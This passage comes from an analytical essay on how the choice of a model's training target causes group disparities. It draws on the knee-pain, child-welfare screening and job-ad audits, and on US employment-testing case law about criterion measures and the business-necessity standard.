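If the extra pain comes from the knee, a better measure of severity should make β smaller. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's scores accounted for 43 percent. If Black patients reported 10 points more pain on average, about 9 points would remain unexplained after adjusting for the grades, and about 6 after adjusting for the scores.

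This suggests that some of the pain doctors could not explain has a cause visible on the X-ray. It also shows that an expert's measurement isn't always a better target than a patient's report. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as an example of building a model to remedy a disparity, whereas most studies look for disparities that models cause.

As an audit of a target, however, the study has a weakness, because reported pain was both what the network learned to predict and the standard by which the researchers judged it. They tested it on new patients, so it had not just memorized the answers, but if people in different groups describe the same pain differently, the network could learn that difference too. A hospital deciding whom to operate on would also want to know who would benefit, which neither the grades nor the pain scores measure directly.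 Records of how patients fared after surgery would be a more independent check, although they exist only for patients who had the operation.

### Removal from home as a stand-in for harm

When someone reports a child to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, state law requires an investigation if the report alleges abuse or severe neglect. Staff decide whether to investigate other reports. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each child from 1 to 20 based on county records. The tool is meant to predict serious harm to the child, but much abuse and neglect never comes to light, so the developers had to train it to predict events that the agency records.

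The first version had two targets. One model predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. The other predicted whether someone would report the child again in that time if staff decided not to investigate. Staff saw whichever score was higher. Within two years, 49 percent of children had another report and 9 percent entered care, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

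The developers dropped the second target, repeat reports, in late 2018. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, by Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), gives their three reasons. A custody dispute can lead to repeated calls about the same child. Black children are also more over-represented in initial reports than at any later stage, so a model that predicts reports tends to give them higher scores. Finally, when the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the model that predicted repeat reports added nothing to the model that predicted removals. The county has since kept removal as the only target, as its human services department confirms in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

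This is a rare example of a developer abandoning a target partly because of its racial effect, but a large gap remained afterwards. Researchers for the American Civil Liberties Union analyzed a later version using data from the county. Their paper, *The Devil is in the Details*, reports that the tool would have labeled 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households "high risk". Staff investigate households labeled high risk unless a supervisor overrides the decision. The researchers did not have the data behind the first version, so they could not tell whether changing the target had narrowed the gap.

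Part of this gap came from how the county used the scores. When the researchers scored each child separately, Black and non-Black children received most scores at similar rates. The gap widened when they followed the county's practice of judging a household by its highest-scoring child. Household size did not explain this, because Black households also had higher scores than other households with the same number of children. An auditor who looked only at the target would have missed the effect of using the highest score.

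The authorities decide whether to remove a child, and the tool can influence that decision. Suppose two groups of 1,000 children face the same danger, and the county removes 10 percent of the children it investigates. If it investigates 500 children in the first group and 300 in the second, it will record 50 removals and 30 removals. A model trained on all 1,000 children in each group would learn that the first group is at greater risk, and its scores would prompt still more investigations of that group. The developers trained the second version only on children whom staff had investigated, which limits this feedback. That restriction does not help if the county is quicker to remove children of one race.

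Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that a model like theirs might predict how the system responds rather than the underlying danger, so they compared the scores with medical records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. The table gives odds ratios, which divide the odds of later treatment for children in high-risk reports by the odds for other reported children. A ratio of 1 would mean no relationship.

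| Reason for treatment | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores were related to injuries in both groups, which is evidence that removal captures some danger. The relationship was weaker for Black children, as would be expected if removal were a poorer proxy for harm in that group. But the odds ratios can't establish label-choice bias, because they compare children only within each group. If 20 percent of lower-risk Black children and 10 percent of lower-risk non-Black children had injuries, the ratios in the table would imply rates of about 26 and 17 percent among the high-risk children. High-risk Black children would then be in more danger than high-risk non-Black children, despite the lower ratio. To test for bias, an auditor would need to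 compare injury rates among Black and non-Black children with the same score.

The cancer row was meant as a check, since abuse doesn't cause cancer and the score should not predict it. The developers concluded that there was no strong relationship. But among non-Black children, the odds ratio of 1.68 was statistically significant and higher than the ratio for abusive injury. For these children, the score may partly reflect how much contact a family has with hospitals and other services, which would make the injury results less convincing. Also, most of the discretionary reports allege neglect, and hospital records are a limited measure of it because neglect often leaves no injury to treat.

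The county's description of the score blurs the difference between the target and the intended outcome. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that the score estimates "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm within two years". A screener who takes this literally could mistake a forecast of the county's own actions for evidence about the family.

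### Can a tool help despite a doubtful target?

A model with a flawed target can still improve on what staff would do without one. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) compared Allegheny County's decisions before and after the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children fell by 19 percent overall and by 46 percent among children with the same score. Two of the three researchers had built the tool, and the study did not examine whether children were better off. A separate evaluation commissioned by the county also found that racial differences fell, but the county had changed other policies at the same time, according to a summary in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny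 Family Screening Tool* (2023).

A randomized trial in Colorado provides better evidence on children's welfare. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to one county's child protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. The agency used a similar model, also trained to predict removal within two years. For about half of the families, chosen at random, staff could see the score when deciding whether to investigate. The researchers followed the children through statewide hospital records, which the developers had not used to build the model.

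Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent. It also lowered an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment by 0.05 standard deviations, which was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.046). The total number of investigations did not change, so staff seem to have made better choices about which families to investigate. Staff who could see the score investigated low-scoring Black children less often than staff who could not, with no detectable increase in harm. But only about 170 of the children were Black, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate increase.

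Every score in the trial came from the same model, so the trial tested whether seeing a score helps but could not test whether removal is the best thing to predict. Staff did not simply follow the score. They did not investigate high-scoring children more often overall, and their notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimated that the model would have done worse without staff, on both harm and equity. They suggest that staff considered how much a child would gain from a visit, whereas the model predicted only the level of risk. The same target might therefore be acceptable when a model advises staff but unacceptable when it makes decisions automatically.

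A more direct target is not always available. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model built to predict child abuse and neglect itself, as recorded in medical diagnoses, from the insurance claims of children aged 10 and under. The model identified 98.5 percent of the recorded cases but correctly cleared only 9.5 percent of the other children. Its AUC was 0.62, meaning that a randomly chosen recorded case would score higher than a randomly chosen other child 62 percent of the time. Allegheny County's tool has an AUC of about 0.76 to 0.78, but it predicts removal rather than abuse or neglect itself.

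This comparison shows that a target closer to the intended outcome can produce a model too inaccurate to use. It does not prove that diagnosed abuse is harder to predict than removal, because Allegheny County's model also used child protection, jail and other county records. Diagnoses are also an imperfect target because, as Grimon and Mills note, they miss most maltreatment. This is why the Colorado index relied on several kinds of hospital visit.

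### Job adverts and the limits of outside audits

Online platforms show a job advert mainly to the users they predict are likely to respond, rather than to everyone the employer wants to reach. Employers can often choose what counts as a response, such as a click or a completed application. If the aim is to reach people suited to the job, a predicted click is a proxy target, and using it could favor one sex even when the employer has asked the platform to reach both.

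Men and women may differ in their qualifications for a job, so a difference in who sees an advert does not prove that the target is at fault. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) addressed this problem by comparing pairs of adverts, run at the same time, for jobs with similar requirements at companies whose workforces differed in their balance of men and women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at the pizza chain Domino's and the grocery service Instacart. Because both jobs required similar qualifications, a platform that selected viewers only by qualifications should have shown the two adverts to similar shares of men and women. The shares differed by more than chance could explain on Facebook, but the researchers found no such difference on LinkedIn.

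Auditors can use this method without the platform's help to find a disparity that qualifications don't explain, but they can't use it to identify the cause. Facebook's predictions might have favored one sex because the model was trained to predict clicks, because past users had responded differently to the two companies, or because of some other input. To isolate the effect of the target, an auditor would have to retrain the same model to predict something else, which only the platform can do. Auditors also have no independent measure of the intended outcome, because nobody knows which of the users who never saw an advert would have been good applicants.

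### How common is the problem?

The table compares the five systems. Only the tax study had both an independent measure from a random sample and a direct comparison of targets on the same cases.

| System | Intended outcome | Target | Independent measure | Effect of changing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS audits of EITC claimants | Unpaid tax | Overclaimed credits | Random audits | Reversed the racial gap in simulations |
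| Knee X-rays | Disease that causes pain | Radiologists' grades, replaced by reported pain | None separate from the new target | Explained more of the racial gap in pain |
| Allegheny County screening | Serious harm to a child | Removal or another report, later removal alone | Hospital treatment | Unknown, but a racial gap remained |
| Colorado screening | Serious harm to a child | Removal | Hospital treatment | Not tested |
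| Job adverts | Reaching suitable applicants | Predicted response to the advert | None | Not established |

In the tax simulations, changing the target affected the gap more than improving the predictions did. Replacing predicted credit overclaims with true ones narrowed the gap from about 1.8 to 1.1 percentage points, while predicting total underpayment instead reversed it to 1.3 points. With the work on health spending, this is good evidence that target choice can cause large disparities in very different fields. The child-welfare and job-advert studies are consistent with that, but their disparities could have other causes.

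These audits don't show what share of deployed systems have the problem. Researchers tend to study systems already under suspicion, and a striking disparity is easier to publish than a finding of none. Both would make the problem look more common than it is. But the studies also depended on cooperation. The IRS shared confidential data and details of how it selects returns, Allegheny County gave the ACLU its data and model weights, and the Colorado agency let researchers randomize access to its tool. An organization with a badly chosen target has good reason to refuse such requests, so the worst systems may be missing from the literature.

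Even in child protection, the studies described here cover only one county in Pennsylvania and one in Colorado, and Rhema Vaithianathan led the development of both tools. According to the ACLU, child welfare agencies in more than half of the states had at least considered predictive tools by 2021, and agencies in at least 11 states were using them. To produce a reliable estimate, auditors would need to draw systems at random from a complete list and have the same access to each one, including those whose owners would prefer not to take part.

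## How have courts judged the measure that a test is meant to predict?

Since the 1970s, courts hearing lawsuits over employment tests have judged choices much like the choice of a model's target. An employer that defends a test by showing that it predicts job performance needs a measure of performance, such as supervisors' ratings or grades from a training course. Psychologists call this the criterion measure. It corresponds to the labels in a model's training data, and an employer can choose it just as badly. Some courts have examined the measure closely, but in one important case the Supreme Court accepted one on thin evidence.

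### How employers validate a test

The EEOC's Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence that a test is job related. Evidence of content validity shows that the test resembles the work, as a typing test resembles a typist's work. Evidence of construct validity shows that the test measures a characteristic that matters in the job. Evidence of criterion-related validity is data showing that scores predict or correlate with important elements of job performance. Developers usually defend models with criterion-related evidence.

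A criterion-related study has five steps:

1. The employer analyzes the job to find out which duties are important.
2. It chooses a measure of how well people perform those duties, such as output, errors or ratings.
3. It collects test scores and performance measures for the same people. In a predictive study, it tests applicants and measures their work later. In a concurrent study, it tests people who already do the job.
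4. It calculates the correlation between the two and checks that chance is an unlikely explanation.
5. It decides how to use the test, for example by setting a pass mark.

With x for the test score, y for the criterion measure and a bar for an average, the usual correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²].

The correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that the two variables have no straight-line relationship. Like an accuracy test, it doesn't show whether y itself is a good measure.

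### A test that predicts biased ratings

Suppose a factory tests eight of its workers, four from group A and four from group B. Their supervisor gives each worker one point for every part they make per hour, then adds three points to the score of each worker in group A, whose background is like his own.

| Worker | Test score | Parts per hour | Supervisor's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 32 | 4 | 7 |
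| A2 | 28 | 5 | 8 |
| A3 | 28 | 6 | 9 |
| A4 | 32 | 7 | 10 |
| B1 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| B2 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
| B3 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| B4 | 22 | 7 | 7 |

The correlation between test scores and ratings is 0.74, which is statistically significant even with eight people. The correlation between test scores and parts per hour is zero. If T is the test score, P is performance and B is the supervisor's bias, then

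Cov(T, P + B) = Cov(T, P) + Cov(T, B).

Here the first term on the right is zero, so the test predicts only the bias. A pass mark of 25 would admit everyone in group A and nobody in group B, even though both groups make the same number of parts.

Hall and Pratt (1976), in *Testing for Competence*, argued that intelligence test scores and success at work may often be correlated only because both depend on class background, including a person's habits, interests and style of speech.

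In the factory, calculating the correlation separately for each group would expose the problem, because the correlation is zero within both groups. But if the supervisor also favored better-educated workers within each group, and the test rewarded education, the separate calculations would still show a correlation and would not expose the problem.

### What the Uniform Guidelines require

The federal rules for such studies are in section 14B of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Justice Department attacked the Guidelines in 2026 and their rescission is pending, but section 14B still explains in detail how to choose a criterion measure. It tells employers to consider possible bias "both in selection of the criterion measures and their application". This covers both a badly chosen measure and a suitable one that supervisors apply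 unevenly.

A measure is relevant if a review of the job shows that it represents important duties, behavior or results. Employers should examine every measure, and how they collect it, for anything that would unfairly change one group's results. They should take particular care when measured performance differs significantly between groups. Because ratings are subjective, employers should also carefully develop the rating method and the instructions to raters.

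An employer can use production rate, error rate, lateness, absence or length of service without a full job analysis if it shows that the measure is important in its workplace. These measures are among the easiest for a company to record, so they are among the most likely targets for a hiring model. The employer must still look for bias in them. Length of service, for example, could understate the ability of people who left because colleagues harassed them.

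If an employer uses success in training as the criterion measure, it must measure that success properly and show that the training is relevant. It can show relevance by comparing the course with the job's important duties or by showing that performance in training is related to performance at work. Written tests used as criterion measures receive close review. Employers must also keep selection test scores out of any judgment that later serves as a criterion measure, because a supervisor who knows that a worker scored high might rate the worker higher as a result.

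Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a test generally counts as related to the criterion measure if the relationship is statistically significant at the 5 percent level, but there is no minimum correlation. With 10,000 people, a correlation of about 0.02 would be significant. The regulations therefore call for close review of a low correlation from a large study if the test has a large adverse impact. They also call for close review when an employer relies solely on a test related to just one of many job duties.

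Section 14B also calls for a study of fairness where there is enough data, mainly from large employers and test developers. A test may be unfair if one group scores lower on it but does not do worse on a measure of job performance. This check works only if the performance measure is sound. In the factory example, groups A and B average 30 and 20 on the test, and their average ratings are 8.5 and 5.5. A single line fitted to all eight workers predicts average ratings of 8.3 and 5.7, so the test appears to slightly overpredict group B's ratings. With parts per hour as the measure, both groups average 5.5, and the test is clearly unfair to group B.

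### Vague rankings at a paper mill

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), three years before the agencies adopted the Guidelines, the Supreme Court rejected a study because of its criterion measure. The employer, a mill with about 650 workers, had reserved its skilled lines of work for white employees until 1964. Applicants for those lines had to pass two general ability tests. The company had adopted one of them, the Wonderlic, without checking it against the work at the mill, and had taken its pass mark from national norms. Some white employees in senior jobs could not pass the tests.

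Four months before trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a concurrent study. Plant officials carried it out without his supervision. They tested 105 employees, four of whom were Black, in ten job groups. Two supervisors, who did not know the scores, compared each employee with the others in the same group and decided who "did a better job than the person they were rating against". The trial court accepted the results as proof that the tests were job related.

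The Supreme Court disagreed, partly because of the rankings. Each group contained several different jobs, and the Court called the standard "extremely vague and fatally open to divergent interpretations". Nobody could tell what the supervisors had considered, or whether they had all considered the same things. The Court did not find that the supervisors were prejudiced. It did not need to, because the company had the burden of proof and would lose if it could not show what its measure meant.

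The Court found three other defects:

- The results were a patchwork. Two versions of the Wonderlic were supposed to be interchangeable, but in one group of six workers, one version had a correlation of −0.25 with the rankings and the other had a correlation of 1.00. The company had not analyzed the skills that each job required, so it could not extend a good result from one job to another.
- Most of the groups were near the top of their lines, although the company used the tests to choose people for entry-level jobs. This could be acceptable only if most new workers would be promoted to the higher jobs within a reasonable time.
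- The study covered experienced and almost entirely white workers, while the applicants were younger, less experienced and often not white.

In a footnote, the Court added that judges should examine a study "with great care" when an interested party controls it during litigation. In another footnote, it quoted the EEOC's warning in earlier guidelines that minority workers might get low ratings even from unprejudiced supervisors, for example because they were new and had less chance to learn the job. The Court sent the case back to the trial court, which could hear new evidence about the tests.

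### Training grades in place of police work

A year later, the Supreme Court was much less demanding. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) is best known for holding that the Constitution forbids only intentional discrimination, but the Court also ruled on whether the District of Columbia police's entrance exam, a test of verbal ability called Test 21, was job related. Applicants had to answer at least 40 of its 80 questions correctly. According to the challengers' *Brief for Respondents*, 87.0 percent of white applicants and 43.7 percent of Black applicants passed between 1968 and 1971.

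The evidence for the test came from a 1967 study by David Futransky of the Civil Service Commission, the agency that then ran federal hiring. He followed 280 white and 81 Black officers appointed in 1963 and compared their test scores with their average grades in recruit school and their later job ratings. The table's figures come from the *Brief for Respondents*.

| Comparison | White officers | Black officers |
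|---|---|---|
| **Share averaging at least 85 percent in recruit school** | | |
| Test 21 score of 40–51 | 63% | 54% |
| Test 21 score of 52–60 | 80% | 70% |
| Test 21 score of 61 or more | 92% | 78% |
| **Share with above-average job ratings** | | |
| Recruit school average below 85 percent | 37% | 41% |
| Recruit school average of at least 85 percent | 51% | 36% |

Test 21 predicted grades in both groups, but grades predicted job ratings only among white officers. The study included so few Black officers that the small reversal in their ratings could easily be chance. It therefore offers no evidence that training was relevant to their work, though it does not prove the opposite. Grades were also a weak measure of success in training, because every recruit passed. Anyone who failed an exam received more teaching and retook it. Futransky chose the 85 percent line himself. He recommended lowering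 the pass mark on Test 21 from 40 to 35, which he thought would not stop recruits from completing the course. That would have raised the Black pass rate to 57.2 percent and the white rate to 90.6 percent.

The Court of Appeals had required the test to relate directly to performance as a police officer. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that recruits needed some minimum verbal skill to get through training. It held that the test's relationship to training results was enough, "wholly aside from its possible relationship to actual performance as a police officer". Even the Civil Service Commissioners, who were defending the test, asked for further inquiry into whether the training exams measured what recruits had learned and whether the course was related to police work. The Court refused, partly because the department had since changed the course.

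Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, objected in dissent that a person with good verbal skills would do well on both written tests, so an employer could justify any verbal entrance test by giving another verbal test at the end of a course. He would have allowed the use of training results only with proof that the course taught things important to the job and that the exams measured whether recruits had learned them.

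This objection is convincing because the majority accepted a measure without evidence of whether it was a good one. But the decision is weaker authority than it looks, because the plaintiffs had made no claim under Title VII. Justice Stevens, who joined the ruling on the test, wrote that the trial court did not have to apply Title VII's standards as strictly as in a case brought under that statute.

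Two months after the decision, the Civil Service Commission published a new study, *Validation of Test 21 for Entry-Level D.C. Police Officers* (Wetrogan and Cundiff, 1976), which followed 263 recruits through a redesigned course based on an analysis of police tasks. Test scores correlated with final grades at 0.49. Among the 96 officers who had received job ratings, grades correlated with overall performance at 0.37. The researchers concluded that performance in training was closely linked to success on the job. This is better evidence than the Court had, but it concerns a different course, so it can't show that the old one was relevant.

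The new study also relied on supervisors' ratings, and its results resemble the factory example in one respect. Test 21's correlation with overall job ratings was 0.36 among all officers, but 0.28 among Black officers and 0.18 among white officers. White officers averaged higher on both the test and the ratings, which raised the correlation when the researchers combined the groups. Either a real difference in performance or biased ratings would produce this pattern.

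The fairness check could not show which of these explanations was right. For written communication, a line fitted to all the officers predicted average ratings of 5.20 for Black officers and 5.45 for white officers. Their actual averages were 5.00 and 5.64, respectively. The differences between predicted and actual averages were not statistically significant. Wetrogan and Cundiff noted that if the test underpredicted white officers' performance, fairness would require adding points to their test scores. If supervisors had underrated Black officers, adding those points would have made the bias worse.

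### Proving the second link

Lower courts had to decide how broadly to apply *Washington v. Davis*. In *Craig v. County of Los Angeles* (1980), the Ninth Circuit considered a written test for deputy sheriffs that about 45 percent of Mexican-American applicants and 23 percent of white applicants failed. The county showed that test scores correlated at 0.60 with scores on written exams at the end of academy training. The trial court found this sufficient.

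The Ninth Circuit broke validation into three steps. An employer must specify the characteristic the test is meant to measure, show that the characteristic is important in the job, and show by professionally acceptable methods that the test predicts it or is significantly correlated with it. The county could validate its test against academy results, but it also had to show that those results mattered to a deputy's work. The judges thought deputies probably needed more legal knowledge than an ordinary person and much less than a lawyer, but they wrote that "an assumption is not an acceptable substitute for evidence of validity". They sent the case back for the county to prove the link between academy results and the job, and to show that the academy's exams fairly measured what trainees had learned.

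To reconcile this with the Supreme Court's decision, the Ninth Circuit pointed to who controlled the measure. It discussed another case, in which the Supreme Court had approved a teacher certification test whose content matched courses at South Carolina's training colleges, which the employer did not run. Los Angeles County ran both the entrance test and the academy, so it could have made the test look valid by testing the same irrelevant skill twice. The Ninth Circuit had warned of this danger a year earlier in *Blake v. City of Los Angeles* (1979), a sex discrimination case against the city's police department. The *Craig* judges also thought the District of Columbia test measured only minimum verbal skills, which the Supreme Court could reasonably assume a police officer needed.

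Even proof of both links might not be enough. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.60 with academy grades, and academy grades have a correlation of 0.60 with job performance. The correlation between the test and job performance must then lie in the range

0.60 × 0.60 ± √[(1 − 0.60²) × (1 − 0.60²)] = 0.36 ± 0.64,

or from −0.28 to 1.00. The test might predict the part of academy performance that depends on reading, while the job depends on a different part. Where the employer has data on the job itself, comparing the test with it directly is more informative than a chain of correlations.

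The court was more lenient about other weaknesses. The study included only people who had passed the entrance test, so nobody knew how those who failed would have done at the academy. The judges decided the correlation was strong enough to infer that these applicants would have failed there too, and did not require the county to hire some of them to find out. They also rejected the argument that the test should predict leadership and the ability to get along with other trainees. An employer must show that a test is related to important elements of the work, but not to all of them.

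In *Blake*, a similar gap in the data helped the plaintiffs. The Los Angeles police had defended a height rule with studies of whether shorter officers were more likely to use strong force, but those studies included nobody under five feet six inches. The plaintiffs also argued that the studies defined the crucial variable ambiguously and didn't control for officers' experience, and that the people coding the data might have been biased. The Ninth Circuit overturned a judgment that the city had won without a trial. It distinguished *Blake* in *Craig*, where the plaintiffs had no data that contradicted the county's study.

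### Height in place of strength

Employers have also used a stand-in when they could have measured the quality they wanted. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned minimum height and weight rules meant to ensure that prison guards were strong. The rules disproportionately excluded women. The Supreme Court answered that if strength was necessary, the employer could adopt and validate a test "that measures strength directly". The Ninth Circuit later quoted those words in *Craig*.

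The Los Angeles sheriff also had a minimum height of 67 inches for men and 63 for women. It eliminated 41 percent of Mexican-American men, compared with 14 percent of other men, and 74 percent of Mexican-American women, compared with 50 percent of other women. The sheriff and a training instructor testified that height was extremely important for commanding respect and restraining people. The Ninth Circuit found no basis in the record for these opinions and rejected the rule. The department had not explained why it couldn't directly measure the ability to restrain someone, and it had no data showing that people were more likely to attack shorter deputies.

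Height here is an input to the decision, like a proxy feature, and neither department used it as a criterion measure. But the same reasoning applies to targets. Once an organization has said what it wants to know, an auditor can ask why it is predicting something else. A lack of other data is a better justification when the intended outcome is hidden, as child abuse often is, than when a simple test or survey would reveal it.

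### What an auditor could borrow

An auditor could turn these decisions and the Guidelines into requests for evidence about a model's target.

| Rule from employment testing | What to request from a model's developer |
|---|---|
| The measure must represent important parts of the job (Guidelines, *Albemarle*) | A description of the intended outcome, written without reference to which data is available |
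| Raters must apply a clear and consistent standard (*Albemarle*) | The instructions followed by the people whose decisions became labels, and a check of how often they agree |
| Success at an intermediate stage must be relevant to the final purpose (*Craig*) | Data linking the target to the intended outcome, separately for each group |
| Test scores must not influence the measure (Guidelines) | Labels from cases that people decided without seeing the model's score |
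| The people studied should resemble the applicants (Guidelines, *Albemarle*) | Results for people whom the system would reject, or a reason for assuming how they would have done |
| An employer should measure the quality directly if it can (*Dothard*, *Craig*) | The cost and difficulty of recording the intended outcome itself |

These rules are specific enough to guide an audit, but they don't set how much evidence is enough. The police training grades that satisfied the Supreme Court would probably have failed under *Craig*. Two auditors with the same documents could disagree about whether a modest correlation with the intended outcome justifies a target. They would be more likely to agree that a developer with no evidence of a link has not justified the target, if they put the burden of proof on the developer, as Title VII puts it on the employer.

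### A test is checked against the measure, but a model is built from it

A correlation between scores and the measure they are meant to predict is weaker evidence for an AI model than for an employment test. Albemarle's tests existed before anyone asked supervisors to rank its workers, so a correlation between test scores and rankings was at least some evidence about the tests. A model learns from its labels, so a strong correlation between its scores and those labels shows only that the training worked.

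Suppose the factory trains a model to predict the supervisor's ratings from each worker's group and their output in a previous job, which happens to equal their current output. The model learns to add three points for group A. Its scores correlate at 1.00 with the ratings, far better than the test's 0.74, and it gives the fastest worker in group B the same score as the slowest in group A. The ability test reflected the supervisor's bias by accident, but the model reproduces it because it was trained to match the ratings.

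The provision in the Code of Federal Regulations closest to this situation is a warning about employers who combine several tests using the weights that best fit one sample of workers. Such weights partly fit chance patterns that disappear in a new sample, so they make the combination look more valid than it is. The suggested safeguards are a large sample and cross-validation, which means checking the weights on people who were not used to calculate them. Developers routinely use both, but neither helps with a biased label, because the supervisor will favor group A among the next eight workers too.

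For a model, the equivalent of a validation study would be to compare its scores with an independent measure, such as parts per hour in the factory or the random tax audits that Elzayn and colleagues used. The rules about criterion measures would then apply to both the labels and the independent measure, which can also be biased. The remedy also differs, because Albemarle could try to justify the same tests with a better measure of performance, while a developer whose labels are unsuitable will usually have to train a new model.

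## When is a target justified?

A model's scores nearly always predict the labels it was trained on. If a court accepts that as proof of business necessity, any well-trained model will pass the second step of the disparate-impact test, and nobody will have to ask whether its target was the right thing to predict. Legal scholars disagree about whether courts would accept it. The answer depends partly on who decides what the system is for, and partly on how strict a justification the law requires, which courts and the Justice Department have described very differently.

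### The circular defense

Suppose a company wants to hire good employees, so it trains a model to predict supervisors' ratings. The model rejects women at a higher rate than men, and some of them sue. The company might defend it as follows:

1. Hiring good employees is a legitimate aim.
2. Supervisors' ratings show who is a good employee.
3. The model's scores predict the ratings accurately.
4. Therefore the model serves a legitimate aim.

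The company has evidence only for the third step, which training all but guarantees. If the supervisors underrate women, the second step is false.

Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the EEOC how a court would probably approach such a case. It would first ask whether the trait the employer is looking for is related to the job, and then whether the model predicts that trait well enough. Under the first question, an employer that predicts something irrelevant could be liable for "improper care in problem specification". But "good employee" has no single measurable meaning, so someone has to choose a specific quantity to represent it, and each possible choice may affect protected groups differently. If a court approves the trait in general terms and then checks only how well the model predicts the chosen quantity, it never examines that choice.

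*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) concluded that accurate models of job-related traits would probably survive a legal challenge. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, rejects the paper's view that "Title VII would appear to bless" such models. She agrees that the usual disparate-impact doctrine fits data-driven bias poorly, but argues that the wording of Title VII itself prohibits that bias and that courts should adapt the doctrine. The research and advocacy group Upturn (2018) called for a vigorous debate about whether correlation should count as a sign of validity. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, explains the underlying problem, which is that accuracy is always relative to a chosen output.

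### Is existing law strict enough?

Selmi replies in *Algorithms, Discrimination and the Law* (2021) that courts already have the tools they need. Employers have relied on correlations for fifty years, and courts have not accepted them without scrutiny. The Supreme Court rejected Albemarle's study even though several of its correlations were statistically significant. In *Bernard v. Gulf Oil* (1988), an appeals court sent the case back for further consideration despite correlations of 0.22 to 0.51, although correlations for most employment tests are only about 0.3.

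Selmi expects the defense to fail when nobody can explain how a model reaches its decisions. The employer could say only that it trusts the algorithm, and the plaintiffs could not propose an alternative to a process that nobody understands. Because the employer has the burden of proof, it should lose.

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Accountability*, also deny that accuracy is enough. They imagine an employer whose workers must regularly lift 40 pounds. The employer tests whether applicants can lift 70 pounds once. This predicts whether they can do the job with 90 percent accuracy, but the capable people who fail are disproportionately women. A 50-pound test would be 85 percent accurate and have no disparate impact. If accuracy were the whole standard, the employer could keep the 70-pound test.

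These arguments show that a defendant does not win automatically by proving a correlation, but they mostly concern a model's inputs, cutoff or opacity rather than its target. A model that predicts medical spending can be completely transparent and still have the wrong target. Selmi concedes that an employer has probably met its burden if its algorithm has a statistically significant correlation with "a valid measure of performance". The circular defense therefore fails only if a court demands evidence that the measure is valid. The Supreme Court demanded that evidence for Albemarle's rankings, but not for police training grades. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools* proposes a more consistent rule, under which a hiring algorithm's validity would depend on whether it reflects the essential functions of the job, as identified by a proper job analysis.

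### Three standards from the courts

The strictest standard comes from *Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). The authority (SEPTA) required applicants for its transit police to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which excluded women disproportionately. SEPTA acknowledged that officers would not have to do this at work, but its expert believed that the cutoff accurately measured the fitness they needed. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit agreed that fitter officers did the job better. It still rejected the theory that "more is better", because any employer with physically demanding jobs could use it to exclude nearly all women. It held that a cutoff with a disparate impact must measure "the minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job in question".

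This does not require an employer to hire people who will probably fail. When the case returned in 2002, the court upheld the running test. It said that SEPTA could not insist on a predicted success rate of 100 percent, but that demanding better than a 5 to 20 percent chance of success was "perfectly reasonable".

*Griggs* requires a "manifest relationship" to the job. This is less demanding than requiring a practice to measure the minimum needed for the job, because a practice can be related to good performance without marking that minimum. The phrase doesn't specify how close the relationship must be. Barocas and Selbst described courts as "all over the map" on how strictly to read the word "necessity" in the statute that followed.

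The Supreme Court used more permissive language in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), which confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The Court said that defendants must have "leeway to state and explain the valid interest served by their policies". Unlike a job requirement, a "valid interest" need not concern the person being judged. Defendants therefore have considerable freedom to choose their goals, but the Court also said they must prove that a policy is "necessary to achieve a valid interest".

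### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The most lenient standard comes from the Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinion of June 9, 2026 would require an employer to show only that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". The office reasons that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to even them out. It argues that because the Constitution restricts the government from requiring racial discrimination, the government may not pressure employers into it either. To avoid finding Title VII unconstitutional, the office reads the statute narrowly, as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

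This reading relies on two sources in particular. In a concurring opinion in *Ricci*, Justice Scalia suggested that disparate-impact law might be acceptable as "an evidentiary tool" to "smoke out" intentional discrimination. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Supreme Court limited liability under part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

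The office would make each step of the test harder for plaintiffs:

- **Disparity.** Plaintiffs must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. They must support this claim with facts from the start of the case.
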